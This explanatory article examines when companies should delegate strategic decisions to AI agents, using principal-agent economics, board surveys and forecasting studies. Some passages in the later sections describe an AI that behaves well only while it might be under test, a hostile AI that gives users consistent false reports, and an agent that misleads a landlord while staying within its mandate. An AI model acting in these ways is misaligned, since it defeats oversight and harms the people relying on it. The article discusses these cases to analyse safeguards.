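# Delegating strategic economic decisions to AI agents: conditions and risks

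## What it means to give a strategic decision to an AI agent

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, payments or other software, with little human direction. Companies, investment funds and public bodies have begun to use these agents for strategic decisions, the kind a board of directors makes when it buys a competitor or enters a new market. The agents mostly advise, but in a few organisations they decide. Strictly speaking, an organisation delegates a decision only when it gives the agent the right to make it, not when it asks for advice. This distinction is harder to draw in practice than in theory.

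### What makes a decision strategic

A clothing retailer is deciding whether to open shops in a country where it has never traded. It would have to sign leases, build a warehouse, hire local managers and spend most of the money before it sold anything there. It would not know for several years whether the move had worked, and withdrawing would recover little of the money. Later choices, such as which neighbouring country to try next, would also depend on this one. The same retailer decides every week how many coats to send to each of its existing shops. If it sends too many, it marks some down and sends fewer the following week.

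Entering the country is a strategic decision because it commits large resources, is hard to reverse, pays off late and shapes later choices, whereas the weekly delivery is routine. Nutt and Wilson (2010), in *Handbook of Decision Making*, describe the common view of strategic decisions in similar terms, as large, expensive and precedent-setting, with real doubt about how to find a solution at all. *What Makes a Decision Strategic?*, a 2018 article, instead emphasizes interdependence. A strategic decision depends on other decisions the firm is making at the time, on what other firms do, and on what comes later. The retailer's plan fits this description because it competes for cash with a refit of the shops at home, and a local rival may respond by cutting prices. Amazon, itself a retailer, uses a simpler test in a letter to its shareholders, based on whether a decision can be reversed. A company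 can make reversible decisions, which Amazon calls two-way doors, quickly and locally, but one-way doors need a more methodical process.

Reversibility is a disputed criterion. *A Formal Theory of Strategy* (Van den Steen, 2013) defines strategy as the smallest set of choices that best guides all the others. It shows in a formal model that irreversibility makes having a strategy more valuable but does not in itself make a decision more strategic. That is a fair point about strategy, but reversibility still matters for delegation. The retailer can try an AI agent on coat deliveries, look at hundreds of results and take the job back if they are poor. But it enters a new country only once every few years, and it finds out about a mistake after it has spent the money.

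### The six steps of a decision

Deciding involves several steps, and an AI agent can take on some of them without the others. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, identified four: initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing among them), implementation and monitoring. AI does much of its work in initiation, so it helps to split that step into three, making six in all.

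1. Framing the question. The retailer could ask "should we enter this country?", "where should our next £100 million go?" or "what do we do about slowing sales at home?", and each question leads somewhere different. An AI agent could draft the question from sales data, board papers and competitors' accounts.
2. Finding options. The company could open its own shops, sell online only, license the brand to a local partner, buy a local chain or stay out. An agent can produce a long list like this in minutes and screen it.
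3. Forecasting. Someone has to estimate demand, rents, exchange rates and the reaction of rivals. An agent can build the estimates, attach probabilities and rerun them under other assumptions.
4. Choosing. Here the forecasts meet the company's appetite for risk. An agent could rank the options, or simply pick one.
5. Carrying out. With access to email and payments, an agent could negotiate with landlords, advertise jobs and order stock.
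6. Reviewing. An agent could compare sales with the forecast every day, and propose expansion or withdrawal.

Fama and Jensen divide the process into steps because the people who make decisions in large companies mostly do not bear the financial consequences. Such companies protect their owners by separating the people who propose and carry out decisions from those who approve and monitor them. At the retailer, managers do the former and the board does the latter. Giving all six steps to one AI agent would remove that separation. Fama and Jensen allow an exception for small firms, where one person can sensibly do everything because that person also owns the business and bears the losses from mistakes. The exception does not apply to an AI agent, which bears no such losses.

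### Four degrees of delegation

The retailer can delegate the decision to varying degrees. With advice, the AI agent supplies analysis and people choose. With recommendation and human approval, the agent works through the whole question and proposes one course of action, which goes ahead only if the board agrees. Under a mandate, the agent acts without asking, but only within a set of permitted actions. For example, the board might vote to enter the country and then let the agent sign leases in five named cities up to a fixed rent, while the directors decide anything beyond those limits. With full authority, the agent decides whether to enter and how, and people learn of it afterwards.

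Mandates are much older than AI. A company's directors have wide powers, but its shareholders keep the right to decide a few matters, such as mergers.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use a different scale, with five levels based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. More usefully, they argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which covers supply chains, also separates autonomy from authority, defining authority as which decisions an agent may make and autonomy as how independently it makes them in practice. An agent that reorders socks unattended for months has a lot of autonomy but little authority. The retailer can therefore buy the strongest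 system on the market without giving it a wider mandate, and use it only for advice.

### Principals, agents and what stays hidden

Long before AI agents existed, economists used the word "agent" for anyone who acts on another's behalf, and "principal" for the person or body the agent acts for. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined the relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some power to decide. The retailer's shareholders are principals to its board, the board is a principal to the managers, and the company is a principal to any AI agent it uses.

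Delegation creates what Jensen and Meckling called agency cost. This is the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behaviour (bonding), and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from the ones that would serve the principal best. At the retailer, monitoring means paying analysts to check the AI agent's forecasts. The AI agent has no money of its own to put up as a bond, so any guarantee would have to come from the provider, the company that trains the model and sells access to it. The remaining loss is what the retailer forgoes if the agent picks a worse country than the one the retailer should have picked.

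Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, gave two reasons why a principal cannot simply check an agent's work. The first is hidden action, where the principal cannot see what the agent does. A patient cannot check whether a doctor is being as diligent as possible, and a poor result proves little because luck also affects it. The second is hidden information, where the agent has observed something the principal has not. The principal may then see exactly what the agent did and still be unable to tell whether it was right. The retailer could face both problems. Its directors may not know whether the AI agent read all the planning rules or only the opening pages. And when the agent recommends entry based on ten thousand documents, they can read the recommendation but cannot judge it.

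### Authority without a vote

Hidden information also shifts power. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In their model, a principal and a subordinate each try to learn which projects are good. If the principal succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If she fails, she does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, provided their aims are not too far apart, because choosing without information would probably be worse. If the principal becomes informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate effectively decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

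Suppose, using invented numbers, that the retailer's directors have a few days to prepare and a 20% chance of understanding the foreign market, while the AI agent has a 90% chance. The board still holds every vote, but it approves the agent's proposal on trust 72% of the time. The directors' own judgement decides in 20% of cases, and in the remaining 8% neither the directors nor the agent understands the market well enough, so nothing happens. Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency shift real authority further towards the subordinate, and part-time directors with thick board papers face a good deal of both.

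An adviser who frames the question has a less visible kind of control over the decision. The World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) illustrates this with market entry. A strategy team asks an AI system to analyse trends, competitors and demand, and receives a few promising directions within minutes. When the leaders meet, they compare those directions without first discussing what the opportunity is. They are still in the "approval loop" but no longer in the "framing loop". This is a thought experiment with no data behind it, but the mechanism is plausible. If the retailer's briefing compares three countries, the directors can question the rents in each and never ask whether the money would be better spent at home.

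Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, draws on the economics of organisations to reach the same conclusion, that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Park also contrasts language models with older software, which produced forecasts that managers used as one input among several. A language model proposes an action with a plausible justification, in a form that suits a busy manager, so decision support starts to work as delegated judgement.

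### How boards use AI in late 2026

Most boards that use AI use it for advice. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed firms, to acknowledge using an AI agent in its boardroom. Executives and directors reportedly use it to plan agendas, analyse material before meetings and counter human bias. The bank's corporate governance director described its use more modestly, telling Retail Banker International that Lloyds was "trialling AI tools" to prepare better for discussions. The chief executive of Board Intelligence, the London firm that supplies the agent, says that giving AI a formal legal vote would be a "dangerous leap".

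Some directors use AI to argue the opposing side, which spares everyone at the table the awkwardness of doing it themselves. Birchall describes a director at an acquisitive company who asks the AI to argue against every deal, and a chief executive who has it play an activist investor. Both stories come from the head of Diligent, another seller of board software.

INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* draws on conversations in 2024 with more than 50 board chairs, vice chairs and committee heads, very few of whom had used AI in their board work. Among the exceptions, an Austrian chair had a language model simulate scenarios for a proposed acquisition, which helped the board conclude that the deal was too risky. A Dutch chair had one re-examine four of her board's conclusions; it confirmed three, and the board went back to debate the fourth. The model's role was formally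 advisory in both cases, but in the Dutch case its answer also determined what the directors spent their time on.

The most quoted figure comes from a Board Intelligence survey of 405 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in Britain, the United States, the Nordic countries and the Middle East, in which 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions should stay with humans as AI improves (Birchall). *AI in the Boardroom* (Chandler, 2026) describes the same 49% as having reached "the implementation stage", which seems too strong for boards that are still discussing where to draw the line. It reports that another 34% had discussed AI without formally proposing changes, and that 15% had left the matter to management. *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices* (Pantelides, 2026), the company's own announcement, omits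 the 49% and says that 84% of boards had discussed which decisions should be led by humans and which by AI. These figures measure only discussion, and Board Intelligence sells board software, so it gains if directors believe that other boards are already acting.

*How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026), a survey of 92 public and 14 private companies by the consultancy Deloitte, suggests lower adoption. Nearly half of the public companies had not formally enabled AI for board work, and most respondents did not know whether their directors used it. Yet OnBoard (2026), another board-software seller, reports that 92% of directors use AI, up from 69% a year earlier, mostly through ChatGPT and Copilot. These findings can both be true if directors are pasting board papers into general-purpose chatbots without telling the company, in which case AI is already helping to frame questions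 for boards that never decided to allow it.

Boards still very rarely give an AI a vote, although Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has given one to an AI board member named SKAI. Outside the boardroom, AI-run businesses such as Skyfall's are towards the same end of the scale. Pantelides told Chandler that boards are mostly not prepared to delegate decisions on mergers, strategy, leadership and crisis response, "and nor should they".

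### The case for handing over more

Supporters' first argument for delegation is speed. Non-executive directors work part-time, often for several companies, and meet a few times a year. An AI agent can go through years of data before the next meeting, and the retailer may have to decide before then if a rival is after the same shop sites.

AI also lowers the cost of scenario planning, which directors often praise but skip for lack of time or money. The retailer that would once have studied two countries can now afford to study twenty. Clients are already asking Diligent for AI specialists on the Middle East or sustainability to replace outside advisers. One chief executive asked, half-jokingly, whether the company's board bot could cost half of what he paid his directors.

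Breadth of information may matter more than either. Park starts from the premise that managers' attention is scarce, so organisations settle for the first acceptable option they notice. AI can pick out what deserves attention, propose options nobody had time to look for, condense long documents, and let a manager test one assumption after another. It might also make a board less dependent on the managers it supervises. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* notes that directors rely almost exclusively on management for data, and treats this as a basic weakness of corporate governance.

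The argument for delegation with the deepest roots in economics is that an AI agent has no personal interest in the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate sometimes recommends the wrong project because it offers perks or a better career. The retailer's head of international expansion will have a bigger job if the company expands abroad, while an AI agent will not be promoted. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers board meetings, told Birchall that AI "removes emotion, stress, and bias".

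That last word claims too much. Mark Freebairn, who runs the board practice at the search firm Odgers, asked Birchall how anyone could test whether an algorithm's advice is right. A system with no career to protect can still err consistently in one direction. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) states more carefully that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, meaning goals they would pursue against their users' instructions, but may still behave in ways their users do not want. One chair in the INSEAD conversations also wondered how AI could make a board more independent of management if the AI had learned only from management's data. At the retailer, that data would be the figures that the head of international expansion put together.

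## When delegation pays: the economic theory

Since the 1970s, economists have studied when someone should hand a decision to a better-informed agent whose aims differ from her own. In their standard model, a principal weighs the mistakes she would make by deciding without the agent's information against the distortion she accepts by letting the agent decide. Applying this model to the retailer takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

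### The standard model

Suppose the retailer has chosen a country and must decide how much to invest there. The best amount is between nothing and £100 million and depends on local demand, rents and rivals. Economists call this amount the state, written θ. On a scale from 0 to 1, a θ of 0.5 stands for £50 million. The directors do not know θ and think every value equally likely. The AI agent has studied the market and knows θ, but it prefers to invest θ + *b*. The difference, *b*, is its bias, which might come from instructions that stress sales rather than profit. If *b* is 0.2, the agent always wants to spend £20 million more than the company should.

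The company's loss is the square of the gap between what it invests and θ, so missing by £40 million is four times as bad as missing by £20 million.

If the directors decide alone, their best choice is the midpoint, £50 million, and their average loss is the variance of the state, 1/12, or 0.083. If they hand the decision over completely, the agent invests θ + *b* and the loss is always *b*², here 0.040. Delegation cuts the loss by about half, even though the agent never invests the amount the company would want.

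Real agents also misjudge markets. If the agent's errors average out to zero, have variance *v* and do not depend on the state, full delegation costs *b*² + *v*. The board should then delegate when

*b*² + *v* < variance of θ.

With *b* at 0.2, *v* can rise to 0.043 before delegation stops paying, which means a typical error of about £21 million.

The right-hand side of this condition measures the directors' uncertainty, which they can reduce by studying the market. The case for delegating is therefore weakest in markets the company already knows. Suppose a week of study halves the width of the plausible range, from £100 million to £50 million. The variance then falls by three quarters, to 0.021, and the loss from full delegation becomes almost twice the loss from deciding alone.

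### Why a limited mandate does better

The board can do better than either extreme by letting the agent invest any amount up to £80 million. When θ is below 0.6, the cap has no effect and the loss is still 0.040. When θ is above 0.6, the agent invests £80 million, which is never more than £20 million from the right amount and usually closer. The overall average loss falls to 0.029.

The agent hits the £80 million cap only when θ lies between 0.6 and 1. The average of that range is 0.8, so £80 million is what the directors would choose themselves if they knew only that the agent wanted at least that much. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the general rule that the cap should equal the decision the principal would make knowing only that the agent has reached it. When every state is equally likely, the cap is 1 − *b* and the average loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

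A cap also makes delegation worthwhile with agents that should not be given full authority. Full delegation beats deciding alone only while *b* is below about 0.29, but capped delegation does so until *b* reaches 0.5. At that point the cap has fallen to £50 million, which is the directors' own guess, and the agent's information no longer matters much.

Ball and Gao trace the model to Bengt Holmström, who proved in 1977 that an unbroken range of permitted decisions is the best mandate in this setting. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek extended the analysis to other kinds of bias and showed that an unbroken range remains best when the principal's and agent's preferences are close enough. But if the agent's bias changes sharply with the state, the principal may do better to offer just two choices, such as a small trial or a full launch.

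### Asking for advice instead

Most boards that use AI ask it for advice and keep the decision themselves. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that a principal does better to give a well-informed agent control than to ask for advice, unless the conflict between their interests is large relative to the principal's own uncertainty.

But an agent with its own aims adjusts its advice to how people will use it. If the directors believed whatever figure the agent gave, it would report £20 million too much. If they subtracted £20 million, it would add another £20 million, and soon they could trust only vague advice. When *b* is 0.2, the most the agent can credibly tell the directors is whether θ is above or below £10 million, and they respond by investing £55 million or £5 million. An agent that knows θ is exactly £10 million wants to invest £30 million, halfway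 between the two, so it gains nothing by lying. The average loss is 0.061, which is lower than if the directors decided without advice but about 50% higher than under full delegation.

| Average loss | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors decide alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Directors ask for advice | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Agent has full authority | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
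| Agent has a capped mandate | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This is awkward for boards, which hold a veto when an agent recommends and people approve. An agent that expects the board to reject ambitious plans will trim them to what will pass, so its proposals reveal less about the market.

This argument assumes that the agent deliberately shades its advice. An AI system might instead report the figure it prefers, θ + 0.2, without considering what the directors will do with it. Directors who knew the bias could then subtract £20 million and get the decision exactly right. Even if they knew only that the bias lay between 0 and 0.4, subtracting the midpoint would leave an average loss of 0.013, less than half the loss under the capped mandate. So the old argument against asking for advice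 is much weaker for AI agents, provided they do not tailor their reports to get their way.

### Who does the homework

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent already knows the state. In Aghion and Tirole's model, learning takes effort, and how hard each side tries depends on who has the right to decide.

Delegation increases a subordinate's initiative but reduces the board's control. When the board keeps the decision, a subordinate who expects it to overrule him has less reason to investigate. Once he has the right to decide, he can always act on what he finds, so he works harder. The board then investigates less, because its findings matter only when he has found nothing.

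In an invented example, each side's favourite project is worth 1 to it, the favourites coincide half the time, and becoming informed with probability *x* costs *x*². If the board keeps the decision, it becomes informed 43% of the time and the subordinate 29%. If it delegates, the board becomes informed 29% of the time and the subordinate 43%, and the board's payoff, after the cost of its own effort, falls from 0.33 to 0.30. But if the favourites coincide 90% of the time, the board does slightly better by delegating, with a payoff of 0.423 rather than 0.416.

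This argument for delegation mostly fails for AI. The possibility of being overruled by the directors does not make an AI agent read fewer leases. If the agent's effort is fixed, keeping the right to decide is never worse for the board in this model, and it is better whenever the board sometimes learns something and its aims sometimes differ from the agent's. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of understanding the market whether or not the board delegates, and their aims coincide half the time. The board's payoff is then 0.53 if it keeps the decision and 0.45 if it delegates it. Delegating also lowers the directors' own chance of understanding the market from about 28% to 5%, because they have little reason left to study it.

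Aghion and Tirole also argue that a principal should delegate decisions that matter little to her, or on which she can trust the agent, and keep those she knows well from experience. They note that companies have traditionally kept long-term investment at head office while leaving purchasing and manufacturing to divisions. By their reasoning, strategic decisions are among the last a company should delegate.

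A compromise is to let the agent act without asking, while the principal keeps the right to stop the project later at a cost. She stops it only when the damage exceeds that cost. This works well for coat deliveries but is worth much less to a retailer that has already signed ten-year leases.

### Trusting an agent with every decision

A company that gives an agent full authority over its strategy does not know which decisions will come up, so it has to prefer the agent's choice in all of them. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) worked out what a principal must believe for such delegation to be rational when the agent shares her goals but not her beliefs. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) applied the result to AI and extended it to agents with different goals.

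The condition is called total trust. Take any quantity *X*, such as the profit from entering the country, and any threshold *t*. If the principal learns only that the agent's estimate of *X* is at least *t*, her own estimate must then be at least *t* as well:

E(*X* | agent's estimate of *X* ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*,

where E stands for the principal's expectation. Directors who hear that the agent expects a profit of £50 million or more must themselves come to expect £50 million or more. The same must hold for rents, exchange rates, lawsuits and everything else that could affect a decision, at every threshold. Dorst and colleagues proved that a principal totally trusts an agent if and only if she would be at least as happy to let it decide as to choose for herself, whatever the decision.

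One half of the proof shows that if total trust fails, there is a decision the directors should not delegate. Suppose that when the agent expects at least £50 million from entry, the directors expect only £40 million. Suppose also that the company can either enter or sell its plans to a rival for a sure sum just below £50 million. The agent enters exactly when it expects £50 million or more, and otherwise sells. In the cases where it enters, the directors expect only £40 million from entry, so they would do better to sell every time than to delegate.

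The other half starts from a decision the principal would rather make herself and constructs a quantity on which total trust fails. An option's advantage is how much better it would do than following the agent. Let *t* be the agent's largest estimate of this advantage across all options and all sets of beliefs the agent might hold. If total trust held, *t* would have to be positive. But the agent's estimate for the option with that largest advantage reaches *t* only in situations where the agent picks that option, and there the advantage is zero because picking it is the same as following the agent. The principal therefore expects zero where the agent expects at least *t*, so total trust fails.

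Total trust does not require a perfect agent. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, the principal thinks two possible states are equally likely. The agent assigns 80% probability to the first state when it is true and 90% to the second when that is true. The principal should let the agent take any bet on which state holds, because its beliefs are always closer to the truth than hers. An agent that reliably assigns 80% to the wrong state does not qualify for total trust, although a principal who knew this could do well by betting the other way.

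Different goals make the condition much harder to meet. Herrmann and colleagues proved that a principal should delegate every decision only if, whenever learning the agent's beliefs and goals would make her strictly prefer one action to another, the agent would prefer it too. Suppose the agent might have beliefs and goals that would lead it to choose *b* when she, knowing them, would want *a*. She could then give it a choice between two plans. If the agent has those beliefs and goals, one plan leads to *a* and the other to *b*; otherwise, both have the same result. The agent would pick the worse plan in the only case where the choice matters, so she would do better to choose herself. The theorem assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and goals, and that actions can be combined freely enough to construct such plans.

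No company is likely to meet that standard with any agent, human or artificial, but most delegation covers only some decisions. People defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not, in Dorst and colleagues' example, about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Herrmann and colleagues describe a principal who will face one bet on whether it rains, at a price she does not yet know. The agent will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She thinks these forecasts are far too cautious, and that it will certainly rain if the agent gives 60% and certainly stay dry if it gives 40%. She should still let the agent decide whether to bet, whatever the price, because it never does worse than she would without its forecast. Once she has heard the forecast, though, she would sometimes disagree with the agent's decision. If a bet that pays £1 costs 90 pence, the agent declines it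 even when its forecast is 60%, while she would accept.

They also drop the requirement that delegation benefit the principal in every case. She can weigh each mistake by how bad it is and how likely the decision is to arise, and delegate if the agent's expected loss is lower than hers. She then has to allow for the agent's reach, meaning the decisions it could face that she could not. In one of their examples, two decision-makers have identical beliefs and goals, but one can choose among three gambles and the other among those three plus two that can only win. On a score where lower is better, the first gets −0.11 and the second −1.57. An agent able to negotiate with a thousand landlords at once might find the retailer a bargain, but its reach can also do harm, because it might commit the retailer to far more leases than any human team could have signed.

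### How far the models fit AI agents

The worked example assumed that the board knew the agent's bias and the odds of each state, but a retailer entering a country for the first time knows neither. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies nearly the same case, a firm expanding into an unfamiliar market, in which the principal knows the possible states but not how likely they are. She judges each mandate by its worst possible result. By this test, no fixed mandate beats full delegation when *b* is at most 0.5, because any mandate that uses the agent's information exposes her to a loss of at least *b*² in some state.

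The £80 million cap has the same largest loss as full delegation, though, at 0.040, so the retailer can keep the cap on this test. But it needs the right upper limit. If the market could justify £150 million, the cap would produce a loss of 0.49.

He and colleagues show that a principal can improve on both by choosing the mandate partly at random. The best rule always allows one low default amount, forbids a range just above it, and sometimes permits a higher range with randomly drawn limits. But when *b* is 0.2, their formula cuts the worst-case loss only from 0.0400 to 0.0393, which seems too small a gain to justify having to explain a random mandate to shareholders. The gain is substantial when the agent is badly biased, with the worst-case loss falling from 0.25 to 0.17 at *b* = 0.5.

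They advise a principal who knows only the largest bias the agent could have to use the mandate designed for that bias, even if the true bias changes with the state. A board that believes its agent overspends by somewhere between nothing and £20 million should plan for £20 million. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) finds that if an agent is too bold in some situations and too timid in others, the principal should give it more freedom where the two sides' preferences cross, since they disagree little there.

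Delegation models do not rely on pay, so its absence is less of a problem for them than for much of the economics of principals and agents, which concerns bonuses and other rewards for good work. Such rewards mean nothing to a system that earns no wage. Alonso and Matouschek, for instance, model delegation by a principal who cannot make payments depend on the decision and can only restrict the agent's choices. Ball and Gao do use restrictions as an incentive, forbidding the choice an uninformed agent would make so that he has to investigate. But a retailer can get an AI agent to investigate by telling it to.

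A harder problem is that the board, unlike the principal in the standard model, does not set all the restrictions. Park calls this "stacked delegation". The company delegates to a system whose limits the provider has partly fixed in training, and the company cannot renegotiate them.

Averaging the answers of several copies of an agent reduces random error but not bias. If the retailer averaged the answers of *n* copies with independent random errors, the loss would be *b*² + *v*/*n*. With *b* at 0.2 and *v* at 0.03, the loss is 0.070 with one copy and 0.043 with ten, and it stays above 0.040 however many copies are used. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

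The clearest advantage of AI agents over human managers is that a firm can test them many times. If the retailer could compare the agent's choices with the right answer in 100 past cases, it could estimate the agent's bias to within about £2 million. With four cases, which may be all it has for decisions about entering countries, the margin of error would be about £9 million.

An agent that can recognise a test might also behave well only while someone is testing it. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse a principal who can hide from an AI whether its task is real. A misaligned system then either reveals its misalignment in a test or behaves well in real use because it might be in a test. With enough tests, the principal can make this method as effective as she likes, and tests still expose some misaligned systems even when the AI has partial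 clues about which tasks are real. But a large acquisition, with its lawyers, rivals and months of negotiation, would be much harder to fake convincingly than a stock order.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) starts from the more pessimistic assumption that the AI may be trying either to help or to do harm, and its user cannot tell which. In the paper's example, 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treatment has a value of 1 for a patient who needs it and −1 for one who does not. The AI observes a trait that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. If the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, an honest AI reports this and the gain is 0.4 per patient on average. A hostile AI can instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. This would also mean that 40% of all patients need treatment, so the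 false report is consistent with the records. The doctors then treat the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and the loss is 0.6 per patient on average.

Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to let the AI influence only a small share of cases. If a quarter of patients need treatment but the AI can single out only 1% of all patients, it can cause at most 1% to be treated wrongly. A retailer with 500 shops could apply the same limit by letting an agent decide the future of five. Entering a country is a single decision, so the board would have to split it into smaller ones, perhaps by opening two shops before committing to a warehouse.

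### Agency rents and actions nobody foresaw

Researchers have also used the wider economics of principals and agents to argue about how dangerous AI could be. The usual measure in this field is the agency rent, which is what an agent gains beyond the minimum needed to secure its work. The economist Robin Hanson read the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as predicting that advanced AI agents would extract enormous rents, and objected that economists' models give little reason to expect that. Christiano answered that even ordinary rents, accumulated over many years, could give AI systems more influence over the future than people have. The models don't cover what an agent does with its gains afterwards.

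They do not even show that AI agents would earn rents. Even when monitoring is weak, the rent can disappear if many equally good agents compete for the work or the principal can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. AI systems are easy to copy, which should increase competition. But agents that do more complex work are harder to monitor, which tends to raise rents. Whether AI agents earn rents depends heavily on the task, and small changes to an economic model's assumptions can reverse its conclusions.

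Very few models have a principal who is less capable than the agent, which is the situation that worries people most about AI. Almost all models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if she cannot see which one it took. Many stories of AI disaster involve an action that nobody had thought of. Economists have built a few models with such actions, but critics say they teach little, because the harm follows almost directly from the assumption that the agent knows something the principal does not. Hanson replies that supply and demand is also a simple model, and a useful one. That seems right, but a board cannot use a model to identify the actions it has overlooked.

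Most of these models also assume that courts will enforce contracts, but a sufficiently powerful AI system might be beyond the reach of courts. One reply is that the "contract" with an AI system is the goal its developers build into it, which the system would have every reason to keep. This reply works only if the developers built in the goal they intended.

The retailer's spending cap has the same weakness on a smaller scale. The cap works because the directors can name the amounts they want to rule out. But an agent that misled a landlord to stay under £80 million would still be within its mandate, unless the directors had also forbidden that.

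## How well AI systems judge strategic questions

The delegation models take the agent's accuracy as given. In the worked example, giving the agent full authority over the investment pays only if its typical error is below about £21 million, and the retailer cannot easily check this. Researchers have tried to measure this kind of judgement by having AI systems write business plans, rank them and predict which ventures will succeed. The best AI models now beat experienced people at ranking small ventures from a written summary. There is much less evidence about decisions like entering a new country.

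### Why strategic judgement is hard to score

An AI system's strategic forecasts are harder to check than weather forecasts, which can be compared with results every day. A retailer rarely enters a new country and waits years for the result, by which time it has probably replaced the software that made the forecast. Even then, it sees only the result of the choice it made. If the new shops lose £10 million, staying out might still have been worse, because a rival could have taken the sites and used the profits to compete with the retailer in its home market.

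Past decisions by other companies would supply more cases, but a model's training data may include how they ended. Target, an American retailer, opened in Canada in 2013 and closed all its shops there two years later. A model trained on the news reports could advise against that plan without exercising any judgement. Removing the company's name helps only if the other details don't identify the company.

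Many researchers have compared AI systems with experts instead of waiting for results. This gives an answer at once, but the experts may be wrong, and an AI system that agrees with them may share their mistakes.

### Agreement with experts

In an early study, *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) took ten business plans from applicants to a European start-up accelerator, a programme that gives young companies money and mentoring. They gave GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI has long since replaced, each entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan. Then 250 people with investment experience rated either the human or the AI version of each plan, without knowing which it was. On average, they scored the AI versions 0.14 standard deviations higher and were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend them for the accelerator.

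The AI version scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than the entrepreneur's plan among the weaker applications, which the accelerator had rejected, and about the same among those it had accepted. GPT-3.5 also started with an advantage, because in every case an entrepreneur had already found a problem worth solving.

In the second half of the study, GPT-3.5 marked 138 plans from a start-up competition. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with those of the human judges, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The human judges agreed with one another less than their average agreed with the AI's, but that comparison favours the AI, because averages contain less random error than individual scores. Agreement between the AI and the judges was strongest on the financial plans, at 0.57, and weakest on innovation, at 0.21.

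Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, compared AI and expert rankings of 60 business models written by AI and another 60 submitted to a competition. They used several language models and varied the role assigned to the model and the wording of the question. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings tended to resemble the experts'. A manager comparing two plans would therefore do better to ask a chatbot many times, in different words and with the plans in both orders, than to ask once.

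Neither study shows whether the experts or the models were right about the businesses. GPT-3.5's agreement with the judges was similar for plans written after its training data ended, so it was probably not relying on information about those businesses from its training data.

### A forecasting tournament with real outcomes

The strongest evidence comes from Kickstarter, a website where the public funds proposed products. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) chose 30 American technology projects that had launched after the training data of every model in the study ended, so the models could not have learned the results in training. They collected forecasts of the projects' results over three days in late 2025, while the projects were still raising money, and put them in a public archive before anyone knew the results. Every project went ahead whether or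 not the forecasters liked it, so the study could also check forecasts for projects they rated poorly.

All the forecasters worked from the same summary of each project, which was about 500 words long and left out the project's name and how much it had raised so far. Each AI model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons, and the researchers ranked the projects by how many comparisons each won. A group of 346 managers split the same 870 comparisons. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or search engines.

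| Forecaster | Correlation with actual ranking | Pairs in the right order | Share of the money raised by the top five projects that its own top five captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best AI model) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Random choice | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The paper's introduction and discussion overstate Gemini's lead over the best human investor by putting the investor at roughly 60% of pairs rather than 67%. With only 30 projects, a lead as large as the actual one would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Gemini's lead over the managers is much less likely to be due to chance. The investors were business students or recent graduates with experience in finance or consulting, so the tournament doesn't show how a veteran fund manager would have done.

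The last column matters most to investors. Five projects raised nearly nine-tenths of the total, so identifying those five was worth far more than ranking the other 25. The managers were barely better than chance at ordering pairs, but they still picked projects that accounted for 85% of that money. A fund that wanted only the big winners would have done about as well relying on the managers as on many of the better AI models.

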